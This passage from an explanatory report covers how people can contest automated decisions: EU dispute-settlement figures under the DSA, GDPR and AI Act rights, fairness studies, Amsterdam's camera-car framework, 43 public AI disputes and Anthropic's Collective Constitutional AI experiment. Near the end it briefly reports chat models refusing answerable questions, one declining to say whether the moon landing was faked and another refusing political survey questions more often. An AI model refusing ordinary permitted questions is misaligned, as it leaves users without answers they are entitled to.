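Article 20 then gives the user at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge. The platform has to reply with reasons and reverse the decision without undue delay if the complaint is justified. Software may help to assess complaints, but the platform can't decide them by automated means alone, and qualified staff must supervise. This is weaker than a right to have a person look at the picture, because the article doesn't limit how many complaints one employee may supervise.

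Article 21 lets the user take the dispute to any certified body, even without complaining to the platform first. The photographer took the dispute to Appeals Centre Europe in December 2025. The centre checks that a dispute falls within its scope and asks the platform for the content. If the content doesn't arrive within 30 days, the centre may decide for the user by default. Otherwise, its staff judge whether the platform followed its own policies. They found that the photo did not break Meta's rules and recommended restoring it for adults only, which Meta did in March 2026.

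Meta could have refused to follow the decision. Eder, Russo and colleagues explain in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that a dispute body's decisions are not binding, although platforms must engage with the body in good faith. Only a court could have ordered Meta to restore the picture. A dispute body has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 if the dispute is very complex. The photographer could have sued at any stage, but a well-reasoned decision can help someone judge whether a lawsuit is worth the cost.

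The dispute was over whether Meta had applied its nudity rule correctly, and Appeals Centre Europe could not change the rule. That limit affects most users, because 99% of platforms' moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced the platforms' own terms, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

### What the reversal figures mean

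By February 2026, users had appealed 165 million moderation decisions directly to the platforms, which had reversed 30% of them. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, an analysis of the largest platforms' reports, gives figures for the second half of 2025.

| Who decided the appeal | Appeals decided | Decided against the platform |
|---|---|---|
| The platform itself | 45.3 million | 39.1% |
| An outside dispute body | 7,770 | 85.5% |

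The first row leaves out Google Search, which reported 17.8 million complaints but no outcomes. Reversal rates varied between companies, from 9.6% at YouTube to 46.2% at TikTok and 93.5% at the online shop SHEIN.

For the first half of 2025, the European Commission reported that dispute bodies had overturned platforms' decisions in 52% of closed cases about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The second row suggests a much higher rate, with platforms nearly always wrong when an outsider checks. The outcomes at Appeals Centre Europe suggest one reason why such figures differ so much.

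| Outcome, April 2025 to March 2026 | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| For the user by default, without reviewing the content | 7,378 | 72% |
| For the user after review | 1,714 | 17% |
| For the platform after review | 1,193 | 12% |

Users won 88% of these cases, but mostly by default, because the platform had not supplied the content. When staff could review the content, users won 59% of cases. They won 52% of the reviewed cases about removed posts, and 48% of those about posts removed under rules on adult nudity, like the photographer's. Most default decisions concerned suspended accounts. Appeals Centre Europe received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspensions, but platforms sent enough material for it to review fewer than 150. Users won 35% of those.

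User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, has a similar gap. It ruled against the platform in 84.4% of all concluded cases and in 72.1% of those that received a substantive legal review. The remaining difference between the two bodies may come from the cases they receive. But users choose which body hears their dispute and the platform pays for it, so a body that often sides with users could attract more business. It isn't possible to tell from these figures whether that has happened.

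The share of appealed decisions that are reversed doesn't measure how often a platform makes mistakes, even when reviewers are careful, because people choose whether to appeal. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts from different users, 50 of them wrongly. Of the 50 users whose posts were wrongly removed, 25 appeal, as do 25 of the 950 whose posts broke the rules. A perfect reviewer would reverse half of the appealed decisions, although only 5% of the removals were wrong. The other 25 wrongly removed posts would stay down because nobody appealed.

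A reversal can also be a mistake, so the two rates used earlier for chat models apply here too: how often an appeal corrects a wrong decision, and how often it overturns a right one. SHEIN's 93.5% could reflect very poor first decisions or a reviewer who agrees with almost everyone who appeals. Someone would need to judge the same cases independently to tell which.

### Winning without getting the post back

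After a dispute body rules for the user, the platform still has to act. User Rights tracks whether platforms handle the content as it recommends, including cases in which it agreed with the platform's original decision. Eder and colleagues, two of whom work for User Rights, report that TikTok did so in nearly 90% of cases and Meta's platforms in about 13%. The share of complainants who got what they wanted was 69% at TikTok, 53% at LinkedIn and below 7% at Meta's platforms. If Meta responds to other dispute bodies in the same way, few complainants get the outcome the photographer did.

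The share of mistakes that an appeal system repairs is a product:

share repaired = share appealed × share overturned × share carried out

In the example of 50 wrongly removed posts, half of the users appealed, and the perfect reviewer decided every appeal in the user's favor. If the platform carried out 13% of those decisions, it would restore about three of the 50 posts.

Appeals Centre Europe still doesn't receive consistent information about what platforms do with its decisions. It made over 1,000 decisions on posts that three civil society organisations had reported as hate speech, and disagreed with the platforms in more than two thirds of them. It knows of only a handful of cases in which the platform then acted. Default decisions are particularly frustrating because the user wins without anyone having examined whether the suspension was right, and the account may stay closed.

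### Loans, jobs and delivery work

For someone whose loan application a bank has rejected, the main right comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, while the DSA doesn't help. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. Organisations may still make such decisions when a contract requires them or the person has given explicit consent. In those cases, Article 22(3) entitles the person at least to obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision.

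A 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice partly resolved Almada's uncertainty about the word "solely", described at the start of this report. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates scores for lenders. The court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily. A bank therefore can't always avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign the refusal.

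Article 22 may also apply to recommender systems. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, states in its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) that choosing content for a user through such a system could count as a decision under the article, notably when it can have serious consequences. It is hard to see how someone would appeal against each of the hundreds of small choices a feed makes in an hour. Objecting to the feed's settings would make more sense.

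Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions based on most of the systems the Act lists as high-risk, such as those used in recruitment or credit scoring. Anyone significantly harmed by such a decision can demand a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article gives them no right to a new decision, so its practical value depends on other laws that grant that right. The text adopted in 2024 set August 2026 as the article's starting date, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems that the article refers to.

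The Platform Work Directive, which covers people who find work through apps, such as drivers and couriers, goes furthest. Member states had to put it into national law by 2 December 2026. A human must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. The worker must receive written reasons by the day the decision takes effect and can ask for a review. If the decision violated the worker's rights, the company must correct it or, where that is impossible, pay compensation. The company must also take steps to prevent similar decisions, which may mean changing the software or no longer using it.

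| Provision | What the person can demand | Time limit for a response |
|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 20 | A free review by the platform, not by software alone | "Timely" |
| DSA, Article 21 | A non-binding decision by an outside body | 90 days, or 180 in very complex disputes |
| GDPR, Article 22(3) | Human intervention, a hearing and a chance to contest | One month, extendable to three |
| AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation | None stated |
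| Platform Work Directive, Article 11 | An explanation, a review, and correction or compensation | Two weeks |

Of these five provisions, only the last expressly links a successful challenge to changes in the system. Under the others, a courier or borrower could win a challenge and the software could make the same mistake again.

### Experiments on feeling fairly treated

Researchers have mostly studied whether appeals make people feel fairly treated, rather than whether they correct wrong decisions. In *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020) ran a large online experiment on contesting social media moderation. They compared several appeal designs with having no appeal. To their surprise, none of the designs improved participants' ratings of fairness, accountability, trustworthiness or their own control.

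Participants' written appeals suggest a reason. Besides disputing the decision, people objected to automated moderation, the system's inconsistency and the aim of moderating content. A procedure that can only uphold or reverse one decision cannot address those complaints.

Lyons, Wijenayake and colleagues (2022) asked in *What's the Appeal?* which kind of review people would choose. Participants repeatedly chose between hypothetical review processes that differed in who reviewed the decision, how they did it and how long it took, which showed how much each feature mattered to them. They preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick result. In a survey, they also considered human review with participation the fairest. One reason they gave was that they believed it offered the best chance of a favourable outcome, but the study didn't test whether human reviewers reverse more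 wrong decisions.

In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita and colleagues (2023) tested explanations, human oversight and appeals separately and together. The 267 participants judged a loan approval process with either high or low stakes. Explanations improved their ratings of the information they received, and the possibility of an appeal improved their ratings of the procedure. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight affected either rating.

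The results on appeals conflict with those of Vaccaro and colleagues, possibly because people assessing a loan procedure value having an appeal available, while people who have to write an appeal are thinking about the decision they are appealing. The studies also used different settings and rating scales, so the disagreement may have other causes.

A second study in the thesis *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems* (Yurrita Semperena, 2025) combined interviews with a large survey and found that human intervention did increase perceived fairness. The effect depended on who the decision-makers were, what type of model they used and where the data came from. This helps to explain the earlier result, because telling applicants that "a human oversees the process" gives them little idea of what that person knows or does. Yurrita Semperena recommends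 showing people where humans are involved throughout the process, not only in the final decision.

For another part of the thesis, Yurrita Semperena interviewed people about a system that detects illegal holiday rentals. They wanted to work with officials to figure out what had happened, and to have other people's support while they disputed a decision. An online form that sends one person's text to a reviewer doesn't meet either need.

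None of these studies compared the reviewed decisions with a correct answer. A company could therefore follow their advice, provide a patient human reviewer and a clear letter, and improve its fairness ratings without reversing any more of its mistakes. Abiri (2026) acknowledges this danger in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, which draws on research by the psychologist Tom Tyler. Tyler found that people accept decisions more readily, even when they lose, if they can speak, receive an explanation and are treated neutrally and respectfully. Abiri wants AI governance to earn that acceptance, but warns that appeals become theatre if they never change anything. Abiri therefore argues that reviewers must have guaranteed access to the evidence, and that their decisions must lead to remedies and changes in policy.

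The EU's dispute bodies are incomplete by that standard. Abiri recommends that silence should not count as a refusal. Appeals Centre Europe follows this by deciding in the user's favor when a platform sends nothing, but the platform can ignore that decision too.

### Can contestability be scored?

In *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable*, Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues (2025) propose a score for contestability from 0 to 1. An organisation answers a questionnaire about eight properties of its system: how explainable it is, who may contest its decisions, how traceable those decisions are, whether people who object are protected from retaliation, whether the system adapts after disputes, who audits it, how easy it is to contest a decision, and how good users find its explanations. A system earns no points without an audit, one for an internal audit and two for an independent one. Ten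 yes-or-no items assess how easy it is to contest a decision, including whether there is help in several languages and a set timeline.

Such a checklist could help a company find obvious gaps before releasing a system. It is weaker evidence that contesting works, because the organisation assesses itself and most items concern features. A platform could earn points for free appeals, translated forms and outside audits while carrying out few of the decisions that go against it.

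The paper also offers a formula that includes results:

contestability = α × explanations people can act on + β × ability to change the system or its decisions + γ × lowest success rate of any group

The Greek letters in the formula are weights that somebody has to choose. The formula uses the lowest success rate instead of the average so that good results for one group don't hide poor results for another. At Appeals Centre Europe, after review, people who wanted harmful content removed succeeded in 63% of cases, those who wanted a post restored in 52%, and those who wanted an account back in 35%, so the formula would use 35%.

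But success is a poor measure if some of the failed challenges were unjustified. A company could get the maximum score on the last term by granting every appeal. The formula would be more informative if it counted only justified challenges and subtracted points for overturning correct decisions.

### Does a second look improve the first decision?

A more basic objection is that appeals come too late and help only people who can use them. Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days on average. A photograph may still be worth restoring after that long, but a post about an election the following week is not, and a creator with a suspended account may lose two months of income.

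Few people take their disputes to a body outside the platform. In the second half of 2025, the largest platforms decided about 3,000 internal complaints for every dispute that went to an outside body. Appeals Centre Europe says that all the platforms it covers should do more to tell users that these bodies exist. HateAid (2025), a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse, tested the reporting, complaint and dispute routes between April 2024 and July 2025 and found serious deficiencies.

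Complaining can also carry a risk, because the DSA lets platforms stop processing complaints from people who repeatedly submit clearly unfounded ones. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* counts about 1.65 million such suspensions in six months, nearly all at YouTube, which also had the lowest reversal rate among the platforms listed. These totals could mean either that YouTube receives an unusual number of worthless complaints or that it judges complaints unusually harshly.

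Organisations can reach people who would not appeal on their own. The Slovak association digiQ reported posts attacking Roma people, migrants and others, and Appeals Centre Europe agreed with digiQ in 84% of the cases it reviewed.

Appeals can also benefit people who never file one, because a platform that expects someone to check its decisions has a reason to make them more carefully. Fiala and Husovec (2022), in *Using experimental evidence to improve delegated enforcement*, tested this in a laboratory game that simulated content moderation. Platforms often remove lawful posts because they risk liability for leaving up illegal ones, and few users object. When players who created content could turn to an outside dispute body, players acting as platforms removed less lawful content and made more accurate decisions. Much of the improvement came from creators defending their posts.

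The result depended on who paid. *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU's Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026) reports that the complainant paid a significant fee. If the complaint succeeded, the platform refunded the fee and paid the dispute body, and the decision was binding. By the same calculation as LookOut's threshold for acting, complaining is worthwhile when the user's chance of winning is above f / (f + V), where f is the fee and V is what restoring the post is worth to the user. If the post is worth €20 to its author and the fee is €10, complaining is worthwhile only with more than a one-in-three chance of winning, whereas any chance is enough if there is no fee.

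The platform's incentive matters more for the reply. In the experiment, a platform paid the dispute body only when it lost a dispute, so wrong decisions cost it more than right ones. In the EU's system, the platform pays whether it wins or loses. It can save money by making fewer mistakes, which would lead to fewer disputes, or by making the appeal route hard to find.

The final law still allows dispute bodies to charge users a small fee, but none of the eleven does. Sullivan and colleagues explain that a body that charges would lose users to those that don't, and argue that the system now rewards quantity over quality. They work with a group of platforms that pay for these disputes, so they have an interest in reducing the number of disputes. But they are right that the experiment tested binding decisions and a real fee, and that the EU adopted neither in practice. Bringing back the fee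 would deter people who have a strong case but little money, or who underestimate their chances.

Eder and colleagues suggest another way for reviews to improve initial decisions. Platforms could use patterns in the review decisions to retrain moderators or adjust the thresholds of automated systems. One adjustment could prevent thousands of similar mistakes, including those affecting people who would never appeal. The proposal is sensible, but a platform that carries out few individual review decisions seems unlikely to learn much from them. For now, laboratory evidence supports the reply, but there is no direct evidence from the EU's system.

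Regulators are working on the more obvious obstacles. The European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, published in November 2026, names five areas that need improvement: which decisions qualify, how platforms share information, how they tell users about the dispute settlement bodies, who pays, and whether platforms implement the results. Meta committed to simplifying reporting and internal complaints, and on 30 November the Commission made those commitments legally binding and gave the company four months to comply. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026) reports that users will reach the tool for reporting illegal content in two clicks instead of 11 to 20.

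Easier access to appeals should bring in more complaints, but more complaints won't show whether platforms' first decisions improve. On 4 December, the Commission opened a public call for evidence on the DSA, covering both internal complaints and outside dispute bodies. The most useful evidence would come from independent reviewers who regularly checked random samples of moderation decisions, including those nobody had appealed. If appeals lead platforms to make first decisions more carefully, the error rate in those samples should fall.

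## Camera cars: a design for a city system that residents can dispute

An appeal can cancel a parking fine, but it doesn't help someone who has never been fined and objects to cameras filming their street. Kars Alfrink and colleagues at Delft University of Technology wanted residents to be able to dispute a city's system as a whole, including its purpose and the policy behind it. Their example is the camera car, which drives around while software recognises what its cameras film.

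*Contestable Camera Cars* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2023) describes how Amsterdam already uses such cars to enforce parking rules. Software reads each number plate and checks it against a national register. A driver who hasn't paid has five minutes after the scan to do so. An inspector then checks four photos for a reason not to issue a fine, such as unloading, and can send a colleague on a scooter if in doubt. People who are fined can see the photos on a website and appeal within six weeks.

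That is a good way to dispute a fine, but cities can also use the cars for other things. During the pandemic, the Rotterdam police used scan cars to check whether people were keeping 1.5 metres apart. People who only walked past a car had no decision to appeal. The police were reprimanded in December 2022 for breaking privacy law, according to TU Delft's *Contestable AI gives citizens more control over smart technology*.

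### Five features and six practices

The framework comes from *Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2022), which combines ideas from 19 academic papers. It has five features, which are parts of the system:

| Feature | Who uses it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in safeguards | Developers | Limit what the system can do alone, for instance by having a second system check its decisions |
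| Interactive controls | Staff who oversee the system, sometimes decision subjects | Correct or override a decision, or add missing context |
| Explanations | Decision subjects and staff | Show how the system reached a decision and why the organisation considers it a good one |
| Intervention requests | Decision subjects, or others on their behalf | Bring in a person who can discuss the decision and change it |
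| Tools for scrutiny | Decision subjects and outside groups | Let people examine the whole system, through documentation and performance figures |

The interactive controls draw on mixed-initiative interaction, with the final decision resulting from a "negotiation" between system and user. The framework also has six practices, mostly for developers, which cover the system's whole life:

- While planning, they try to foresee harm and make contestability a condition for accepting the system.
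- During design and data collection, they let the people affected argue over what the system should measure and which values it should follow.
- While building and testing, they check for bias and leave time to act on feedback.
- After launch, they monitor results and treat corrections and appeals as signs of wider faults.
- Throughout, they teach staff and the public what the system can and can't do.
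- Also throughout, trusted outside bodies inspect it, including material that the operator may keep secret from the public.

Most of the 19 papers were theoretical, and Alfrink and colleagues had not tested the framework when they published it. They also exclude decisions that leave no time for a dispute, such as those of a self-driving car.

### A camera car that looks for rubbish

The team made a video of just under two minutes to show how the framework could apply in a city. It describes an imaginary service based loosely on a real pilot in Amsterdam. A camera car recognises rubbish in the street, the system maps where there is most of it, and the city sends its trucks there first.

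Some people feel spied on by the camera cars and use public spaces less. The software mistakes other objects for rubbish, which leads to confrontations with the collectors. And because the model was trained on old data, it gradually becomes less accurate as the streets change, and rubbish piles up where no truck comes.

The residents first use explanations to understand what the system does. They then contact the city through a channel built into the service, discuss the problem with a representative, and decide together what to do. As a result, the city displays the car's purpose on the vehicle and discards personal data before the car transmits anything. A person checks the images before a truck goes out, and developers regularly update the model with new data.

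Unlike most successful appeals, these disputes change the service for everyone. But a careful city could have made all three changes before the first car went out, as the framework recommends for the planning stage. The resident who feels spied on gains the least from them, because a labelled car still films the street. In the video the two sides settle on a response, and the paper gives no rule for what happens if they can't agree.

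This service exists only as a concept. The team showed the video to civil servants to start a discussion. In *Envisioning Contestability Loops* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2024), 18 practitioners used the framework to redesign an existing public system and produced ten designs, which were also concepts.

### How a dispute could reach the software and the policy

In a city, residents elect a council, the council and its executive set policy, and developers turn the policy into software. Alfrink and colleagues used their interviews with civil servants to identify five ways a dispute can enter this process. The examples below are illustrative.

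| Route | Example |
|---|---|
| A resident disputes one decision | "That was my furniture, and I was moving house" |
| Residents take part in developing the software | People from several districts test it before launch |
| Residents take part in making policy | They argue before the council that the cars should not film at all |
| Developers look for patterns in disputes | Forty complaints about furniture lead them to retrain the model |
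| Policymakers look for patterns in disputes | The council changes the rule on what people may leave on the pavement |

Alfrink and colleagues found that Amsterdam concentrated on the first two. The last two could also help people who never complain, as in Eder and colleagues' proposal for content moderation. Retraining the model would not fix software that correctly applies a bad rule, so some disputes have to reach the council before developers can do anything useful. But interviewees said that when a new city government changed policy, nobody routinely updated the programs that carried out the old one.

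### What the civil servants expected to go wrong

The team interviewed 17 Amsterdam civil servants for 30 to 45 minutes each in 2022. Ten worked in innovation and research, so they knew pilot projects better than services in daily use. The interviewees were broadly sympathetic to the idea but named many obstacles, which the researchers grouped into 13 challenges.

Residents may not realise that an algorithm played a part in a decision, and some wrongly believed that the parking cars recorded the appearance of passers-by. City staff also wrongly described one model as 80% accurate. Its score of 0.8 measured how well the areas it marked in a photo overlapped with the real objects, not how often it was right. Amsterdam publishes a register that explains its algorithms, but Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga (2025) argue in *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* that transparency is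 meaningful only when people can act on what they learn.

Six interviewees raised "reporting inequality", in which affluent neighbourhoods report more stray rubbish than poorer ones and get better service as a result. The pilot behind the video was partly meant to correct this, since a camera car can scan every street whether or not anyone complains. A system that changes in response to complaints could bring the problem back. Suppose the model misses 100 piles of rubbish in each of two districts, and residents report 40 in one and 10 in the other. Developers who retrain the model on those reports will have four times as many corrections from the first district.

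Other obstacles lay inside the city organisation. Departments passed complaints around without acting on them. Contracts with suppliers typically ran for three years, and the city could not add new requirements until the next tender. Moving a successful pilot into daily use could take three to five years. Staff could report flaws directly to developers through an internal system, but residents could not, and the city had no way to use their feedback to retrain models. Talking to everyone in person would take too much labour. One interviewee pointed out that the staff who handled freedom of information requests were already two years behind.

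These are the views of people who had just seen a short video. The team did not interview any residents, who might have named different obstacles or rejected the cars altogether.

### Should a city aim for agreement?

The framework draws on agonistic pluralism (from the Greek *agon*, a contest), which the political theorist Chantal Mouffe sets out in *Deliberative Democracy or Agonistic Pluralism* (2000). She argues that conflict is a permanent part of politics and that no rational consensus can include everyone, so a democracy should give conflict a fair outlet, where opponents treat each other as legitimate adversaries. For example, one resident may want clean streets while another wants no cameras outside the house. They may still disagree when both know all the facts, so a city that announces a consensus among residents has probably left someone out.

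Alfrink and colleagues therefore expect people to agree on the procedure for settling disagreements, but not on every decision. Any settlement is provisional, and the losing side can raise the matter again. Alfrink's thesis, *Contestable Artificial Intelligence* (2024), comes with blunter propositions for debate, including "Governments cannot be trusted around Artificial Intelligence". Another is that efforts to get better at predicting AI's social consequences are "ineffectual and unproductive", which is hard to reconcile with a framework in which developers are first asked to foresee harm.

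Mouffe's opponents are deliberative democrats, above all John Rawls and Jürgen Habermas. They believe that free and equal citizens can reach a reasoned agreement if the discussion is fair. In the version that Mouffe quotes from Seyla Benhabib, everyone has the same chance to speak, and anyone may question the topic or the rules of the discussion. Deliberative democrats know that real discussions fall short of this, but treat it as a standard to work towards. Two points support their view. A city has to decide whether the car drives down a street, and Tyler found that people who lose accept a decision more readily if someone has explained it.

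The video is closer to this view than to Mouffe's, because a resident and an official talk until they settle on a response. According to Alfrink and colleagues, an agonistic system would also let people refuse to have a computer assess them at all. The rubbish service doesn't offer that choice.

A third view is that a city should leave it to experts to get things right. For some questions this is the best approach. There is usually a correct answer to whether a bag on the pavement is rubbish, and inspectors who visited random streets would find the model's mistakes without depending on who complains, which would avoid the problem of reporting inequality. But inspectors can't determine how much privacy a clean street is worth. A sensible city would measure errors itself and use its limited discussion time for questions of purpose and fairness. Projects that invite the public to help write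 a model's rules also address questions of purpose and fairness.

### Forty-three real disputes

*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) is the best source of evidence on how institutions behave when people dispute their AI systems. The researchers found 87 candidate cases in a public database of AI incidents, two earlier academic collections and the news. They kept cases in which identifiable people made specific demands of an identifiable institution, and stopped at 43, when further cases added no new patterns.

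The challengers were affected individuals, public-interest groups, workers and professional bodies, and regulators, usually in combination. Affected individuals acted alone in only two disputes. Three disputes were solely about a system's output, such as a chatbot's wrong answer, while in 30, people objected to how the institution operated, including its secrecy or lack of human oversight. This supports Alfrink and colleagues' view that a channel for appealing individual decisions is not enough.

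Institutions responded in six ways, often using several in one dispute. The counts come from the researchers' coding of each case.

| Response | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Defend the system | 20 | Boris Johnson called an exam-grading algorithm "robust" |
| Keep information secret | 16 | Idaho called its formula for care budgets a trade secret |
| Deny responsibility | 15 | Air Canada argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity |
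| Deny or play down harm | 15 | Cruise at first left out of its reports that its robotaxi had dragged a pedestrian |
| Limit who can challenge it, or where | 9 | Clearview AI argued that it fell outside European jurisdiction |
| Make small concessions or delay | At least 5 | Amazon kept monitoring warehouse workers while appealing a fine |

In 16 of the 43 disputes the institution abandoned the system, in six the challengers got nothing or only a symbolic result, and 16 were still unresolved in some respect. These numbers are not a success rate, because the earlier collections covered, among other subjects, systems that institutions had discontinued, and all the disputes were public enough to leave a record.

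Pi and colleagues identify five factors that influenced the results: whether the harm was concrete and traceable to someone, whether challengers formed a visible coalition, how much the institution would lose by giving way, whether anyone could enforce a decision, and how the challengers framed their case. Strength in one did not make up for weakness in another. Authors who sued Anthropic over pirated books had a court that could enforce the law, and won a settlement of at least $1.5 billion. European regulators fined Clearview AI €95.7 million for misusing personal data, but the company has avoided paying most of it.

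Thirteen disputes ended within the year they began, but three of those achieved nothing or only a symbolic result. Pi and colleagues single out four in which the institution dropped its system. In each, the harm was immediate, it was clear who was responsible, and the institution had a cheap alternative. But the researchers identified these factors after they knew the outcomes, so the factors are better at explaining past disputes than predicting new ones.

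### Would a designed channel have changed the outcome?

Nobody can rerun these disputes, so the last column below is a judgement.

| Dispute | What happened | Likely effect of the framework |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford's vaccine priorities, 2020 | Frontline hospital staff protested at their exclusion, and Stanford dropped the algorithm within days | Would probably have prevented it |
| UK exam grades, 2020 | An algorithm lowered nearly 40% of A-level grades, and the government restored teachers' grades within days | Might have prevented it, but individual appeals would have been too slow |
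| Idaho's care budgets, since 2012 | The state agreed in 2017 to replace its formula, and still had not finished by 2026 | Earlier access to the formula, if the state had cooperated |
| San Francisco's facial recognition ban, 2019 | The city banned its own use of the technology, but voters weakened the oversight of police surveillance in 2024 | Little, because residents already had a route through the council |
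| São Paulo's metro cameras, since 2022 | A judge suspended facial recognition, and another court allowed it again | Little, because people objected to the system's existence |

The framework would help most before launch. At Stanford, anyone who compared the list of chosen staff with the list of people treating patients could have seen the problem. This also counts against Alfrink's proposition about predicting consequences, at least when they are this easy to check.

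Idaho is a harder test because the state resisted at every stage. When it refused to reveal its formula, the people whose care it had cut argued that they had no fair opportunity to challenge the decision. The court-ordered settlement of 2017 required a new formula and better appeal rights, which was close to a designed channel for disputing decisions. Eight years later the state had still not fully provided it, and in March 2025 a court found the state in contempt for its delays and appointed a supervisor.

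The framework assumes that people who disagree about a decision can agree on how to settle it. In many of these cases, the institutions disputed how to settle it too. Air Canada, for example, denied that it was the party that should answer, and Clearview AI denied that European regulators had any authority over it. A voluntary channel can't resolve such disputes, so the legal rights described in the previous section still matter.

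The study can't show how often good channels work, because disputes that a city settles quietly would rarely reach the news or a court. The Air Canada passenger might never have gone to a tribunal if someone with the authority to refund the fare had read the first complaint.

The framework's requirement for records that let people trace a decision may be its most useful part against an unwilling institution. One Amsterdam civil servant told Alfrink and colleagues that when a case file includes the data behind a model's prediction, a judge who rules on the decision is implicitly judging the model too. Another described a parking case in which the city could show the court exactly what its camera car had captured, and won. If the images had shown a mistake, the driver could have used them as evidence.

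## Writing a model's rules with the public: Collective Constitutional AI and its successors

The camera-car framework lets residents of one city dispute that city's system, but a language model has users everywhere and learns many of its habits in training, before any of them can object. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation in San Francisco, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, then trained a model on the result. OpenAI has since collected opinions on its own rules from a similar number of people. In both projects, people other than the participants turned these opinions into rules, and the outcome depended heavily on how they did it.

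### How a written principle changes a model

Most chat models learn partly from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and training makes the model more likely to write the kind they prefer. The values behind those choices remain implicit in thousands of judgements. Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, has a model make some of the comparisons using a written principle.

Suppose the prompt is a request for an insulting message to a colleague. The model in training writes two replies. A model then compares them using an instruction such as "Choose the response that is most respectful" and picks one. Training repeats this with many prompts and different principles, and rewards the model for writing replies like the ones picked. The finished model doesn't look up the principles when it replies, so a user can't find the rule in the conversation and delete it.

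*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal paper, argues that the public can understand and debate a written list more easily than the opaque choices of paid raters. That is true of the list, but the judging model still has to interpret words such as "respectful". According to *C3AI* (2025), Kundu and colleagues found that a few general principles produce a relatively harmless assistant, while specific ones give finer control.

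### From 1,127 statements to 95 ideas

For the 2023 experiment described in *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region. They couldn't match by race because the survey company's tools didn't allow it. They also screened out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. The filter excluded some people who may be affected by generative AI without choosing to use it.

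Participants used a modified version of Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. They had to cast 30 votes before adding a statement, which reduced repetition. The researchers supplied 21 initial statements, including that AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities and that it should protect free speech even when the content might be harmful.

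Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and anything that a list of principles could not achieve, which left 275 statements. For example, they dropped "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model could not report anything.

Polis then sorted the voters into two groups according to how they had voted, with roughly two thirds in the larger group. The researchers scored each statement by multiplying the two groups' levels of agreement:

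score = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

A statement supported by 86% of each group scores 0.74. A statement supported by 95% of the larger group and 50% of the smaller group scores only 0.48, although about 79% of all voters agree with it. The team took the highest-scoring statements until it had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own list. That put the cut-off at 0.723, so only the first of these two statements would be included.

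*Alignment as Jurisprudence* warns that this process is a kind of majority rule. The multiplication partly answers this objection, because the larger group can't get a statement adopted alone. But it protects only groups that show up in the voting pattern. If wheelchair users make up 2% of voters and otherwise vote like everyone else, their objection to a statement will barely change its score. The formula also discards statements that divide people, as Mouffe's agonistic pluralism would predict of a search for consensus. Voters were less divided than one might expect, though, with a gap of 75 percentage points between votes for and against on the median statement.

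Finally, the researchers merged statements with similar meanings and turned them into instructions, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They tried to change as little as possible, but acknowledge that the cut-off, the merging and the rewording depended on their judgement.

### What the public's model did differently

The team trained one model on the public's list and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. The two lists shared about half their ideas. The public's list put more emphasis on impartiality, clear answers and access for disabled people, and more often described what the AI should do than what it should avoid.

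| Test | Public's list | Anthropic's list |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness rating | 6 ± 9 | 8 ± 9 |
| Harmlessness rating | 0 ± 9 | 22 ± 9 |

For the two ratings, people chatted with two models at once and chose the reply they preferred. On this scale, a 22-point lead means winning about 53% of comparisons. The last row is harmlessness in the paper's text, which favours Anthropic's list, but "harmfulness" in its table, which would favour the public's. The difference was only just statistically significant, so it matters little which label is right.

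The clearest difference was in social bias, which the researchers measured by testing whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question doesn't contain enough information to answer it. The public's model was less biased on all nine dimensions. Huang and colleagues suggest that the relatively large improvement on disability may be due to the public's emphasis on accessibility.

However, the researchers trained only one model on each list. The public's list was also phrased more positively and had no repetition, while the word "harmless" appears six times in Anthropic's. Either difference might have affected the result, so the result doesn't show that involving the public reduces bias.

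When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained why scientists agree that it was real, and the other model refused to answer. On political survey questions, the public's model seems to have refused more often. Its answers were two to three percentage points less representative of every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. This is not necessarily a failure, because people had asked for an impartial model.

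The researchers had no direct measure of whether the model followed its list of principles. They also left the model to resolve conflicts between them. If a user proudly shares a bad poem, "most friendly" and "as unbiased and objective as possible" call for different replies, and participants never decided which should take priority.

These models are from 2023, so their scores are now only of historical interest. The experiment still showed that a developer could build a working model from public votes without making it noticeably less capable.

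### OpenAI's survey and what it changed

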